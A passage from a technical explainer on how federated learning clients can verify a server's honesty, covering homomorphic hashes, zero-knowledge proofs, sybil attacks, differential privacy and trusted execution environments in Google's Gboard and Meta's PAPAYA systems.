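7 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12

and the committees stop because it is not zero. They learn only whether the total is zero, not the weights themselves. The real calculation uses such large numbers that different weights have almost no chance of giving zero.

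The system needs an honest majority, genuine public keys and a public source of randomness. One training step on MNIST with a model of about 500 weights took each client less than 0.7 seconds of computation. But clients can no longer inspect the weights or test the model on their own data, so they have to rely on the consistency check and the secrecy of the committees' calculations.

### The limits of consistency

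#### The same manipulated model for everyone

A server can pass every consistency check by sending the same manipulated weights to the whole cohort. *AnoFel* (2023) assumes a public bulletin board that nobody can alter, but its threat model still allows the server to manipulate the model it posts there each round. Secure aggregation makes such an attack less effective but does not always stop it. SEER, for example, succeeded against the combined updates of four or eight clients.

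Consistency does make these attacks easier to discover. In the earlier example with a million clients, 5,000 of them volunteers, an attack on one random client had a 0.5% chance of reaching a volunteer. If all 1,000 clients in an honestly selected round must receive the same model, an attack has about a 99.3% chance of reaching at least one volunteer. The server would also have to send the manipulated weights to any auditor's test phone in that round.

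#### Models that are meant to differ

Some systems deliberately send different models to different clients. A server might send slow phones a compressed version whose weights are rounded to steps of 0.01, so that 0.2374 becomes 0.24. Both versions are legitimate, but their hashes differ. The server could publish a list of hashes, one for each permitted version, and clients could use the hash of the whole list in their masks. An auditor with the full model would have to repeat the compression to check that the server had not added a manipulated version to the list. This works only if the compression always gives exactly the same result.

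Personalised models cause a similar problem. If each client keeps its own last layer on the device, clients can hash only the layers they share. This is unsafe if the server supplies the personal layer. The server can set all of that layer's weights to zero, which stops gradients from reaching the shared layers. It can then carry out Pasquini and colleagues' attack even though every client's hash matches.

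In asynchronous federated learning, clients start and finish at different times, so the server combines updates from several versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent the attack efficiently in this setting. The server could add up the updates for each version separately, but each sum would then include fewer clients and hide their updates less well.

#### Publishing the weights

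Publishing every round's model also helps people who want to attack the model or learn about its training data. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, an attacker who controls a single client normally sees only an outdated version. The current version would help someone trying to corrupt the model with false updates. Boenisch and colleagues reply that publication adds little risk, because the server already sends each model to hundreds or thousands of clients, any of which could leak it. They acknowledge that even unmanipulated models can reveal training data.

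A log that contains only hashes of the models doesn't expose their weights, and clients can still use it to check that they all received the same model. However, an outside auditor cannot test a model from its hash, so someone who received the weights has to supply a copy. The auditor can then confirm that the copy is genuine by comparing its hash with the one in the log. A client that saved a suspicious model could therefore have it audited without the server's help.

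## Proving that the update was computed correctly and from real participants

A log of hashes can prove that every client received the same model, but the server could have manipulated that model before logging its hash. To rule this out, someone has to check that each global model was computed correctly from the previous one. This does not require the clients' data, because the change from one model to the next depends only on the sum of their updates.

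### A record that anyone can recompute

The check relies on commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. *zkFL* (2023) defines a commitment scheme as two functions. The first takes a message and a secret random number and returns a short string. The second takes the message, the number and the string and checks that they match. A client that publishes the string cannot later claim that it committed to a different message.

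With commitments, each round can leave a public record:

1. The server logs the hash of W(t), and each client in the cohort publishes a commitment to its update.
2. The server publishes the sum of the updates, S(t), and the number of clients, M.
3. A checker confirms that S(t) is the sum of the committed updates.
4. The checker calculates W(t+1) = W(t) + S(t)/M in exact integer arithmetic and compares its hash with the next log entry.

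If all rounds pass, the server has not changed any weights between them. The starting model needs a separate safeguard, because Goldwasser and colleagues insert their backdoors by tampering with the random numbers used to generate the initial weights. The server should therefore generate W(0) from a public random value that it could not choose. If training starts from an existing model, the record proves nothing about how that model was produced.

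For a Gboard model with 2.4 million weights, the sums from 3,000 rounds take up about 29 gigabytes. That is a feasible download for an auditor but too large to expect of a phone.

### Verifying a sum without seeing its parts

Step 3 is the difficult one, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *VeriFL*, solved this with a linearly homomorphic hash. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives the formula for an update m with d entries:

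h(m) = g_1^(m_1) · g_2^(m_2) · … · g_d^(m_d)

The bases g_1 to g_d are fixed and public. Multiplying two hashes adds their exponents, so the product of the clients' hashes equals the hash of the sum of their updates.

Suppose there are two weights with the bases 2 and 3. One client's update is (1, 2) and the other's is (2, 1):

h(1, 2) = 2¹ × 3² = 18

h(2, 1) = 2² × 3¹ = 12

18 × 12 = 216 = 2³ × 3³ = h(3, 3)

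If the server reports the sum as (4, 3), its hash is 432 and the check fails. With ordinary numbers, anyone could factorise 18 and read off the update, so real systems use a mathematical group where nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponents, a task called the discrete logarithm problem.

#### The protocol step by step

In VeriFL, each client hashes its update and sends the other clients a commitment to the hash. The clients then run secure aggregation as usual, and the server returns the sum. After that, the clients open their commitments to reveal the hashes. Each client multiplies the hashes together and compares the product with the hash of the sum it received.

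The commitments prevent a client that colludes with the server from choosing its hash after seeing the others. In the example, the server tries to pass off the false sum (4, 3), whose hash is 432. Once the first client has revealed 18, a colluding second client could announce 432 / 18 = 24, and the false sum would pass the check. The second client cannot do this if it has already committed to 12.

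The extra traffic grows with the number of clients but not with the size of the model. If a commitment, its opening and the hash together take 100 bytes, a client in a cohort of 6,500 downloads about 0.65 megabytes. Computing a hash is slow because it takes one exponentiation per weight. A device that computes 20,000 exponentiations per second would need two minutes for 2.4 million weights.

Later schemes were designed to reduce this overhead. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes one, LightVeriFL, that checks several rounds in a single batch. This helps a hospital that joins every round more than a phone that joins only one. In *VerSA*, Hahn, Kim and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier protocols for requiring either a trusted setup among all users or bilinear pairings, a computationally heavy cryptographic operation.

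#### Checking the whole history

Clients in VeriFL check the sum only after they have sent their updates, which is too late to protect them in that round. The check is more useful to clients in the next round, if they can see the record of it before they train.

The same hash can shorten that record. If the cohort size is always M and the arithmetic is exact, the sums from all earlier rounds add up to M times the total change in the model. Therefore

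h(M · (W(t) − W(0))) = h(S(0)) · h(S(1)) · … · h(S(t−1))

A phone could generate W(0) from the public random value, compute the left side, and compare it with the product of the logged hashes, one per round. At 32 bytes each, 3,000 hashes take up 96 kilobytes. Auditors would still have to confirm that each logged hash is the product of that round's client hashes. The formula would be longer if the server carried momentum or other state from round to round, and the equation would not hold if the server added secret noise.

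#### Clients that the server leaves out

A correctly computed sum may still leave out some clients. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients cannot distinguish a deliberate omission from an ordinary dropout, so a protocol that tolerates dropouts has to offer a weaker guarantee. In the earlier example, the gradients −1.0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.06. If the server claims that the first client lost its connection, the average becomes 0.325 and every hash still matches.

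The server can also obtain the secrets that remove a client's mask by lying about who is online. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence in which the server must announce the online clients on a public ledger. This makes it harder for the server to give different clients different lists, but it also reveals who took part.

### When the server does more than add

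Hashes are enough to verify a plain sum, but many servers also filter out suspicious updates, which involves comparisons, divisions and square roots. A zero-knowledge proof can cover these calculations. It convinces a verifier that someone computed a function correctly, without revealing the secret inputs.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs for a server that removes sabotaged client models. The server first compares the direction of each model with a reference. If any model looks suspicious, the server measures how far each one is from the previous global model and removes the outliers.

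The researchers simplified the proof by checking answers instead of repeating calculations. To prove that matrix C is the product of A and B, the server shows that A(Bv) = Cv for a random vector v. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. To prove that a whole number x is the square root of y, rounded down, the server shows that y lies between x² and (x + 1)². If y is 30, x is 5, because 30 is between 25 and 36.

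A client can check the resulting 128-byte proof in 3 milliseconds. Producing it took 33 seconds for a small convolutional network and 100 seconds for ResNet-56, on a cloud machine with 16 processors. These proofs cover only one layer of each model, which in the convolutional network has 7,936 of the 1,199,882 weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for that whole network would take about 83 minutes.

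The proof system also needs a one-time setup that the server must not run alone, because anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs. The bigger privacy problem is that the server sees every client's model, so it can extract data from the models even if it proves that it filtered them correctly. The proof must also refer to models that the clients committed to, or the server could prove a correct calculation on invented models.

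#### Several servers that check one another

*PRoVeFL*, the multi-server system for institutions, filters updates without showing them to any single server. The servers jointly create an encryption key and a secret random multiplier r. Each client splits its update into one part per server, encrypts each part multiplied by r, and publishes a commitment to every weight. The servers calculate on the encrypted parts and jointly decrypt only the multiplied results. Multiplying by a positive number preserves order, so the servers can still find the largest values or the closest pairs. Another server checks each result against the commitments and stops if one is wrong.

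A sybil could help a colluding server work out the multiplier r. If the sybil sent 3 and the server sees 51, they know that r is 17. The protocol therefore adds a random number to each result, too small to change the order.

The table compares the system with two earlier multi-server designs, Prio and ELSA, for 500,000 weights and 200 clients. The comparison uses a simple limit on the size of updates.

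| System | Time per client | Sent per client | Time per server | Sent per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 78.3 s | 262 MB | 457.9 s | 0.01 MB |
| ELSA | 38.0 s | 258 MB | 31.4 s | 12,800 MB |
| PRoVeFL, two servers | 0.73 s | 20 MB | 3.52 s | 10 MB |
| PRoVeFL, four servers | 0.74 s | 20 MB | 3.41 s | 10 MB |

The test machine had 112 logical processors, so a phone would take longer. More elaborate filters also require more resources. Krum, for example, compares every pair of updates and keeps the update closest to the others. With 200 clients and only 100,000 weights, it required 26 gigabytes of communication. Krum is also a poor choice for privacy, because the update it selects becomes the global update, which exposes one client's contribution to everyone.

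The commitments, as the paper describes them, have a more general weakness. For a weight's update u, the client publishes g^u, where g is public. If u is a whole number between −65,536 and 65,536, anyone can calculate all 131,073 possible commitments and find u by looking up the match. The discrete logarithm problem is hard only when there are too many possible exponents to try. Including a fresh secret random number in each commitment would prevent this, but the verification equations would then have to account for those numbers.

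The servers do the checking, so the client has to trust that at least one of them is honest. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* calls it a strong assumption that two servers will not collude. The assumption is more plausible if rival hospitals run the servers than if one company rents them all.

### Proofs about what clients send

A proof that the server added the updates correctly does not show that the updates themselves were reasonable. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with proofs that each client's update obeys a public rule, such as a maximum length.

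Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares and gives one share to every other client. Any t shares can reconstruct a secret, while t − 1 reveal nothing about it. For example, with t = 2, a client can hide the number 5 in the line 5 + 2x and hand out the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the 5. The clients check the proof on their shares and then add up only the shares of valid updates.

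The server can correct wrong shares because there are more than it needs. With n shares, it can tolerate q wrong ones and e missing ones as long as

2q + e < n − t + 1

With 99 shares, t = 11 and 10 dishonest clients, up to 68 shares can be missing. The system can therefore remove a bad update and carry on, while a system that only detects bad updates has to abandon the round. In a test with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, each training iteration on MNIST took 2.4 seconds.

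Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the server enforces the rule honestly. They argue that it wants a good model and so has no reason to accept an invalid update. But a server that runs its own sybils has a reason to accept invalid updates from them. Any t sybils in the cohort can also combine their shares to reconstruct the target's update. In the example above, 11 sybils among 100 clients would be enough.

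Even an honestly enforced rule does not exclude sybils, because an update of zeros is within any length limit.

### Noise that only the server knows

Differential privacy complicates the public record if the server adds the noise. The new model is then

W(t+1) = W(t) + (S(t) + Z) / M

where Z is the noise, which has to stay secret and could therefore hide a manipulation. The server also cannot publish the exact sum S(t), because anyone could subtract it to find Z.

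Closing this gap requires a proof that the server drew the noise Z as agreed. The server could commit to a secret seed before the round, then generate the noise from that seed and a public random value that appears afterwards. It would also give a zero-knowledge proof that the published model contains the committed updates and this noise. Without the public value, the server could try many seeds and keep the most useful one. With a million attempts, it could choose the sign of the noise on about 20 weights. That is a small number in a large model, but the server could repeat this every round.

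Such a proof would take a long time to produce. The proof by Han and colleagues took 33 seconds and covered about 1.27 million elementary steps. If generating noise took 100 steps per weight, a model of 2.4 million weights would need 240 million steps, or about 1.7 hours at the same speed. By comparison, a round of the later Brazilian Gboard model took about ten minutes.

The proof would also show only that the published model is sound. The server that generated the noise could still subtract it and see the exact sum.

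With distributed noise, the server has nothing extra to prove, because the committed updates already contain the noise.

### Sybils in a correctly added round

A server can use sybils to manipulate the model while every proof in the public record remains valid. If it fills a whole cohort with them, it can choose the next model outright. To move a weight from 0.50 to 0.80, for example, it has each sybil return an update of 0.30. The average update is then 0.30, the commitments open correctly, and the recomputed model matches the log. The next real client receives the manipulated weights.

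Clipping slows this down. Replacing the weights of a layer with 1,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs with different weights of typical size 0.02 moves the model a distance of about 50. With a clipping limit of 1, this would take about 50 rounds of sybil updates. The log would contain those rounds, so an auditor who inspected the models might notice the change.

The server can also use sybils to isolate a real client's update. If three sybils send 12, 20 and 9 for some weight and the proven sum is 57, the target sent 16. Boenisch and colleagues point out that proofs of honest training would not prevent this. The sybils could train on real photographs and add the right amount of noise, and the server would still know exactly what to subtract. The privacy definition in *EIFFeL* allows the same subtraction. It protects everything except the sum of the honest clients' updates, and if there is only one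 honest client, that sum is that client's update.

#### How many honest clients it takes

Boenisch and colleagues tested how much protection other honest clients provide. They simulated a round with secure aggregation and distributed noise, in which 50 participants each held 20 examples. The server used trap weights, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 participants were replaced with sybils.

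| Honest clients, including the target | Sybils | Target's data individually reconstructable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 86.7% |
| 2 | 48 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 45 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

The server can isolate some of the target's examples without controlling every other client. With ten honest clients in the round, it could still isolate 40% of them, though the reconstructions were noisy. With 40 honest clients it isolated none, but that result is specific to this attack and this model. A layer with more neurons could separate more examples.

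The target's own noise protects it less than one might expect, because the server can average much of it away. With trap weights and batches of 100, the same example could appear on its own in up to 70 of 1,000 neurons, each time with different noise. Averaging 70 copies reduces the noise by a factor of √70, or about 8. The copies are not labeled by example, so the researchers grouped similar reconstructions automatically before averaging them.

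Google placed 189 test devices in Gboard's training for research, which shows that an operator can add far more than 40 of its own devices to a live system. Nobody has accused Google of using the test devices for this attack.

### Keeping sybils out of the cohort

#### Selection the server cannot steer

The attack is easy because the server chooses who trains with the target. Clients could instead select themselves with a verifiable random function. Each client uses its secret key and a public random value to compute a number and a proof that others can check with its public key. It joins the round only if the number is below a threshold. Lotto, a 2024 selection protocol, uses such functions. The public value must appear after clients register their keys, or the server could generate keys until it found some that qualified for a particular round.

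Random selection makes a cohort resemble the whole population. If half of all registered clients are sybils, a target in a cohort of 50 has about a 1 in 216,000 chance of being grouped with at least 40 of them. But if 90% are sybils, this would happen in most rounds.

The server could still falsely claim that honest selected clients had dropped out. Clients can limit this by refusing to reveal a sum unless it includes, say, at least two thirds of the selected clients. If 65 of 6,500 selected clients were sybils, the sum would then include at least 4,269 real clients.

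Random check-ins are a simpler form of self-selection, in which each client picks a random time to take part. Boenisch and colleagues note that self-selection reduces the server's power but makes the system considerably more complicated to run. They also discuss Biscotti, a blockchain system that favours clients whose past updates resemble those of others. A sybil can gain this advantage by sending ordinary updates until it receives a target.

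#### Device certificates

Selection helps only if the server cannot register sybils cheaply. A certificate stored in a phone's hardware could prove that each client is a separate physical device, so the server would have to buy a real phone for each sybil.

At $100 per phone, the 40 sybils in the experiment would cost $4,000 if the server chose the cohort. If the cohort were instead drawn at random from a population with a million real clients, the server would need about 4.4 million phones, costing about $440 million, to get an average of 40 sybils among the target's 49 companions. Certificates and random selection therefore work much better together than separately.

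Certificates don't prove that participants are real if the server's operator issues them, as could happen when a phone maker trains its own keyboard model. Boenisch and colleagues make a similar objection to public key registries, since a dishonest server could register its sybils (fake clients it controls) before training starts. An independent issuer would have to limit how many certificates it grants and publish the total.

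#### Proof of participation

FedPoP lets a client prove that it helped train a model, for instance to claim a share of the profits. After a round, the clients jointly sign the model, and at least a set number of them must contribute to the signature. The server also gives them a shared secret key. A client can later use the signature and the key to prove its participation to a company that uses the model, without revealing its identity.

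The system added 0.97 seconds to each round in the prototype, and proving participation took 0.0612 seconds. But İşler and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could give the shared key to anyone, and 49 sybils could sign a model as validly as 49 real clients. The anonymity also makes it harder for a targeted client to find out who else took part.

### Enough noise to need nobody else

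A client that cannot verify the other participants can fall back on local differential privacy, which protects it even if everyone else in the round is a sybil. This adds more total noise than a distributed noise scheme would, and the difference grows with the size of the cohort.

When clients share the noise between them, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation of about σc/M per weight. With full local noise, it is σc/√M, which is about 81 times as large in a cohort of 6,500. To get local noise down to the shared-noise level, the server would need about 42 million clients (6,500²) in one round. That is more than the 35.5 million devices available at any point while Google trained the Japanese Gboard model.

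A client could compromise by assuming that at least 100 members of its cohort are real. If every client adds noise with a variance of about σ²c²/100, those 100 together supply the full amount. The noise in the average is then about 8 times as large as with distributed noise, instead of 81 times. The client needs evidence for this assumption, and verifiable selection and certificates could provide some.

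Boenisch and colleagues also suggest calculating the noise jointly, inside the cryptographic protocol that adds the updates. Nobody could then leave out the noise, and the server would see only the noisy sum. They knew of no such protocol in 2023 and expected one to require too many resources for models with many weights.

### Who the client still has to trust

A client that wants both a verified model and a protected update has to trust several parties besides the server. An auditor must check the sums, someone must supply public random values that the server cannot predict, and the certificate issuer must not create extra identities. Enough of the other device owners must also be independent of the server. These conditions are realistic for a group of hospitals that know one another, but a phone owner has to assume that most of them hold.

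The client must also trust its own software, which computes the commitments, adds the noise and performs the checks. Boenisch and colleagues note that this software is usually proprietary and often written by the company that runs the server. They recommend publishing the source code so that outsiders can audit it. Until better protections are in use, they advise people to join federated learning only if they trust the server.

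## Letting hardware vouch for the server's code

A client can check the program that produces a server's results instead of checking the results themselves. If the program is public and the server runs it unaltered, nobody has to replay the training or prove that a sum is correct. But the operator controls the machine and could publish one program while running another.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that encrypts a running program's memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor can also sign a statement of which code it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. With this attestation, the client has to trust the processor's manufacturer, usually Intel or AMD, but needs to trust the server's operator much less.

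### How a phone checks a server

Google's current systems follow a design that Eichner, Ramage and colleagues set out in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). A phone uploads data only after these steps:

1. Google publishes the program's source code and build instructions. The build is reproducible, so anyone who follows the instructions gets the same file, bit for bit, and the same hash.
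2. Google signs the hash and enters it in Rekor, a transparency log run by an independent non-profit.
3. A server loads the program in a TEE. The hardware measures the firmware, and each layer of software then measures the next, up to the program itself.
4. The processor signs a statement that ties these measurements to a public encryption key generated inside the TEE.
5. The phone checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that it accepts the hashes, and that the log contains them.
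6. The phone encrypts its data with the public key and uploads it.

If Google deleted the line of code that adds privacy noise, the program's hash would change. Phones would reject the new program unless Google also entered its hash in the log, where outsiders could see it. The signed statement has to include the encryption key, because otherwise the operator could forward a genuine statement from a machine running the logged program but substitute the operator's own key.

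Large jobs need many TEEs, and a phone cannot check them all, so it checks only one program, a key service that holds the decryption keys. The phone attaches an access policy to its data, listing the programs that may process it. For example, a policy might allow one program to select records and a second to publish a noisy sum with ε of at most 1, with each program reading the data once. The key service checks the attestation of every program that requests a key and refuses any that the policy does not list.

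The key service also has to stop the operator from running an approved program too often. If the operator could repeat a calculation 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would cut the noise to a tenth. The service therefore keeps its record of past uses in the same protected memory as the keys, so erasing the record would also destroy the keys.

Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that phones rely on the log's operator to handle the signing key properly. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) adds that a log running in a TEE does not need the outside witnesses described earlier, but that the surrounding system must still record every relevant event in the log that users inspect.

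### Meta's PAPAYA

An attested program may do only a small part of the server's work. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Meta used to train a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Its secure aggregation protocol uses Intel's SGX, an early type of TEE.

Moving whole updates into the TEE would have been slow. For a 20-megabyte model, the researchers estimated 6.5 seconds of transfer time per 1,000 clients. Each phone instead adds a random mask to its update and sends the masked update to an ordinary server. It sends the TEE only an encrypted copy of the 16-byte seed that generates the mask.

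Suppose two phones have the updates 4 and 9 and the masks 50 and 20. Each phone adds its mask to its update and sends the result, so the ordinary server receives 54 and 29 and adds them to get 83. The TEE regenerates the masks and releases their sum, 70, once enough phones have taken part. The server subtracts 70 from 83 to get 13, the sum of the two updates.

Before sending anything, the phone checks the hash of the TEE's program and its settings, such as the minimum number of clients, but the attestation does not cover the model. Phones download the model from a content delivery network, and the server that creates the next version runs outside the TEE. A dishonest server could therefore still use Pasquini and colleagues' attack, sending one phone a normal model and the others a model that produces zero updates.

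The TEE could prevent this if each phone sent a hash of its model along with the seed, and the TEE combined only masks that came with the same hash. The server could still send every phone the same harmful weights, and because Huba and colleagues left differential privacy for future work, no noise would limit what the sum of the phones' updates revealed.

Meta later built a separate system for statistics, which Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues describe in *Federated Analytics in Practice* (2024). Its TEE adds up the phones' reports, removes results that come from too few people, and can add noise. A phone can refuse a query whose privacy settings are too weak. Srinivas and colleagues say the system would be a poor fit for training models.

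### Why Google moved training off the phone

In 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* stated that Google's service did not log individual updates or give anyone access to them, but outsiders had no way to check this. In 2024, Daly and colleagues called the lack of verification a main challenge and sybil attacks on secure aggregation an open problem.

Practical problems also motivated the switch to a TEE. The most accurate methods of adding noise either depend on earlier rounds or require phones to be selected at random, and both are hard to implement when the phones add the noise. Rounds also stalled or failed when too few phones responded in time, and the phones' memory and processing power limited the size of the model. With a TEE, the server can do the heavy computation and add the noise centrally, while outsiders can still check the code.

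In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025), Van Overveldt and Ramage announced Google's first use of this approach, which was to collect statistics. Phones upload words that are missing from Gboard's dictionary, and the TEE releases only the common ones, with noisy counts. The system found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. It guarantees an ε of about 1.1 per device per week, while the previous method guaranteed an ε of 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads.

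The second use was in Recorder, an app for Google's Pixel phones. According to Lagzdin and Ramage in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a language model inside the TEE sorts transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. The transcripts come from users who turned on a setting to help improve the app.

In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* described analytics as the main production use of Google's design, and model training as a promising next step. By September 2026, Google was using the design to train Gboard models.

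| Described in | System | What the attested code does | Does it train the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Meta's PAPAYA for learning | Adds up the masks | No, phones and an ordinary server do |
| 2024 | Meta's PAPAYA for statistics | Adds up reports, and can add noise | No model |
| March 2025 | Gboard's search for new words | Counts words and adds noise | No model |
| October 2025 | Recorder | Sorts transcripts and publishes noisy totals | No, it runs a finished model |
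| September 2026 | Gboard's language models | Computes gradients, adds noise and updates the weights | Yes |

### Gboard training inside the TEE

In the new Gboard system, phones upload their encrypted training examples once, and the server runs every round without further help from them. Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that a Japanese model trained on 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days. The earlier system had reached about half as many devices in 38 days.

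In a live test, users typed about as fast with a new English model as with the one then in use, although the new model's privacy budget was only a third as large. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model so far has 10 million weights, no more than phones could already train.

The access policy contains the complete Python program that controls the training, along with hashes of the software that runs it. Anyone can read these in the public log and build the software from source. But outsiders cannot see everything, because the operator can supply settings, data and some proprietary processing steps while the program runs.

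The program can still enforce a limit on privacy loss when the settings are secret. In one example policy, it calculates the total privacy loss from the settings it receives and stops if the result exceeds 0.58 on a standard scale called zCDP. An auditor can confirm this limit without knowing the settings.

The program also restricts which saved states training can resume from after a crash. Suppose it releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206. It can resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because the operator would then get a second version of the round-200 model with different noise.

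This system no longer fits the usual definition of federated learning, because the one in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* requires raw data to stay with the client. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that instead requires clients to control their data and which programs may use it.

### How far attestation answers the four questions

The client's four questions were about harmless weights, honest training, consistency and real participants. Attestation helps answer each one only to the extent that the approved program addresses it.

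| Question | PAPAYA, 2021 | Gboard training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights harmless? | Not checked | Phones receive no weights to train, and noise limits what any weights can reveal |
| Did honest training produce them? | Not checked | Yes for the training steps, but not for weights supplied at the start |
| Did everyone receive the same thing? | Same program and settings, but perhaps not the same model | Phones check that their policy is in the public log |
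| Are the other participants real? | Not checked | Not checked, but the noise does not depend on them |

#### Harmful starting weights

If the Gboard operator supplied trap weights, the gradients might well contain recoverable text, but they would exist only inside the TEE. The operator would see a model made from clipped and noisy updates. Differential privacy limits what that model reveals about a device, whatever the starting weights. The TEE also hides the noise from the operator, which solves the earlier problem of a server that adds noise and then subtracts it.

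Eichner and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds even if secret code processes each person's data before the clipping step, as long as that code handles one person at a time and retains nothing between people. Otherwise the code could replace 1,000 people's data with 1,000 copies of one person's, and noise meant to hide a single contribution would be far too small.

Attestation does not show that the operator chose the starting weights honestly. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the operator can supply them after the TEE has issued its signed statement. The operator could supply a model with a backdoor, and the approved program would train it. To prevent this, the public program could accept only a starting model with an agreed hash, or it could generate the weights from a public random value, as in the public record described earlier.

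#### Sybils

A TEE will accept data from fake clients if they follow the upload procedure. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) show how an apparently harmless calculation could then expose someone. Suppose Alice's data belongs either to one group, "normal", or to two, "normal" and "embarrassing". The system uses the 83rd percentile of the number of groups per person to choose one of its settings.

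The attacker adds 82 sybils with one group each and 17 with two. Alice's number is then the 83rd smallest of 100, so the setting equals her number and reveals whether she is in the embarrassing group. Cheu and colleagues avoid this by also adding noise to the percentile calculation. They also warn that requiring a minimum number of people per result fails against sybils, because an attacker can invent enough people to reach the minimum.

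The approved program therefore has to protect each client even if all the others are fake. Central differential privacy does this by adding noise, and the TEE lets clients confirm that the server adds it. PAPAYA's learning system added no such noise, so it would not protect a client if all the others were fake.

### Attacks on the hardware

#### Side channels

A TEE hides the contents of memory, but the machine's operator can still observe which areas of memory a program uses, how long it runs, and how much data it sends. These indirect leaks are called side channels.

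Eichner and colleagues describe a weakness in AMD's SEV-SNP, the trusted execution environment (TEE) their system uses. SEV-SNP always encrypts a given value at a given memory address in the same way. Suppose a program sets a flag to 1 if a person typed a certain word. An operator who can read the encrypted memory could compare it before and after the program processes that person's data, and see whether the flag changed.

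Side channels could also expose encryption keys or the privacy noise. Programs can hide how they use memory by accessing it in random patterns, but this slows them down considerably. Eichner and colleagues had not added such protections to their software and treated side channels as outside their design's scope. They noted that secret code supplied by the operator probably makes these attacks more effective.

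#### Physical attacks

Eichner and colleagues also excluded attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, saying these attacks required great sophistication and had no known remedy. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that needed only cheap equipment. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. The attacker also needs administrator control of the machine, which a server's operator already has.

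- **Battering RAM**, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used an interposer that cost about $50. On servers with DDR4 memory, it read protected data under SGX and defeated attestation under SEV-SNP.
- **WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded DDR4 memory traffic and recovered the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations.
- **TEE.fail**, by an overlapping team, extended the method to newer DDR5 memory for less than $1,000. It extracted secret keys from programs protected by SEV-SNP and by Intel's newer TDX, including attestation keys in some cases.

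Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside what their products were designed to prevent.

A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because it lets the operator run altered code on an ordinary machine and sign a statement that the approved program is running in a TEE. The source code, log entry and signature would all look correct to a phone. In Google's design, the operator could also send the false statement to the key service and receive the keys to data that phones had already uploaded.

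These attacks are hard for a hacker who breaks in over the internet, but much easier for a company that owns the data centre. Clients would be safer if a separate company ran the machines, because the operator would then need that company's help to carry out an attack. It would also help if the key service accepted only specific processors, since a key stolen from any other machine would then be useless.

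#### A second layer of protection

Google's researchers expect further TEE failures. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Gascón and Raykova describe a system that adds cryptography so that a broken TEE does not expose individual data. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server can add the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which already includes noise. Google announced the system for measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work.

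This method computes sums, but Gboard training needs each person's examples in readable form to calculate gradients. Gascón and Raykova say they are exploring how to support more kinds of computation. For now, an attacker who broke the TEE during Gboard training could read the text itself, instead of having to reconstruct it from updates as on the old system.

Deleting the decryption keys after a set time, such as 30 days, limits how much data an attacker could read. But phones cannot verify that the keys are deleted on schedule. A TEE has no trustworthy clock, so an operator could keep keys past their deadline by supplying the wrong time.

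The approach also depends on the hardware manufacturer not colluding with the operator, as Cheu and colleagues state. Lagzdin and Ramage hope to use Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in future systems. If the security of those systems depended on a TPU, Google would be both the manufacturer and the operator.

### The software on the phone

The phone's software checks the attestation. A dishonest operator that also writes this software could release a version that skips the check or sends a second, unprotected copy of the data. Proof that the server runs the right program would not reveal this.

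Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that users could inspect the source code of some federated learning clients, such as Android's Private Compute Core, but not others, and that confirming which code a phone runs was possible but difficult. Eichner and colleagues explain that suitable TEEs are not widely available on phones, and that the client code is often built into apps whose builds nobody else can reproduce. Google publishes the code that checks the server, but a user still has to establish that the installed app contains it unchanged.

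Reproducible builds of the whole app would allow this comparison. A public log of app releases would also help, because without one an operator could send a special version to one person, just as a server can send one client a different model. The phone's operating system would have to check that the app is in the log, since a malicious app could skip the check.

Hospitals have an easier task because they can build the client from source and run it on their own machines. Some systems attest the clients as well. Intel's OpenFL can run client code in TEEs at each institution, so the server can confirm which program produced an update. Attestation does not show that the training records are genuine.

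Most users will never read source code, so they depend on others to review it. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed parts of Google's Private AI Compute, which uses TEEs to run trained models for users. The review covered server source code, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the transparency log and administrator access. It did not cover Gboard training, which is a different system.

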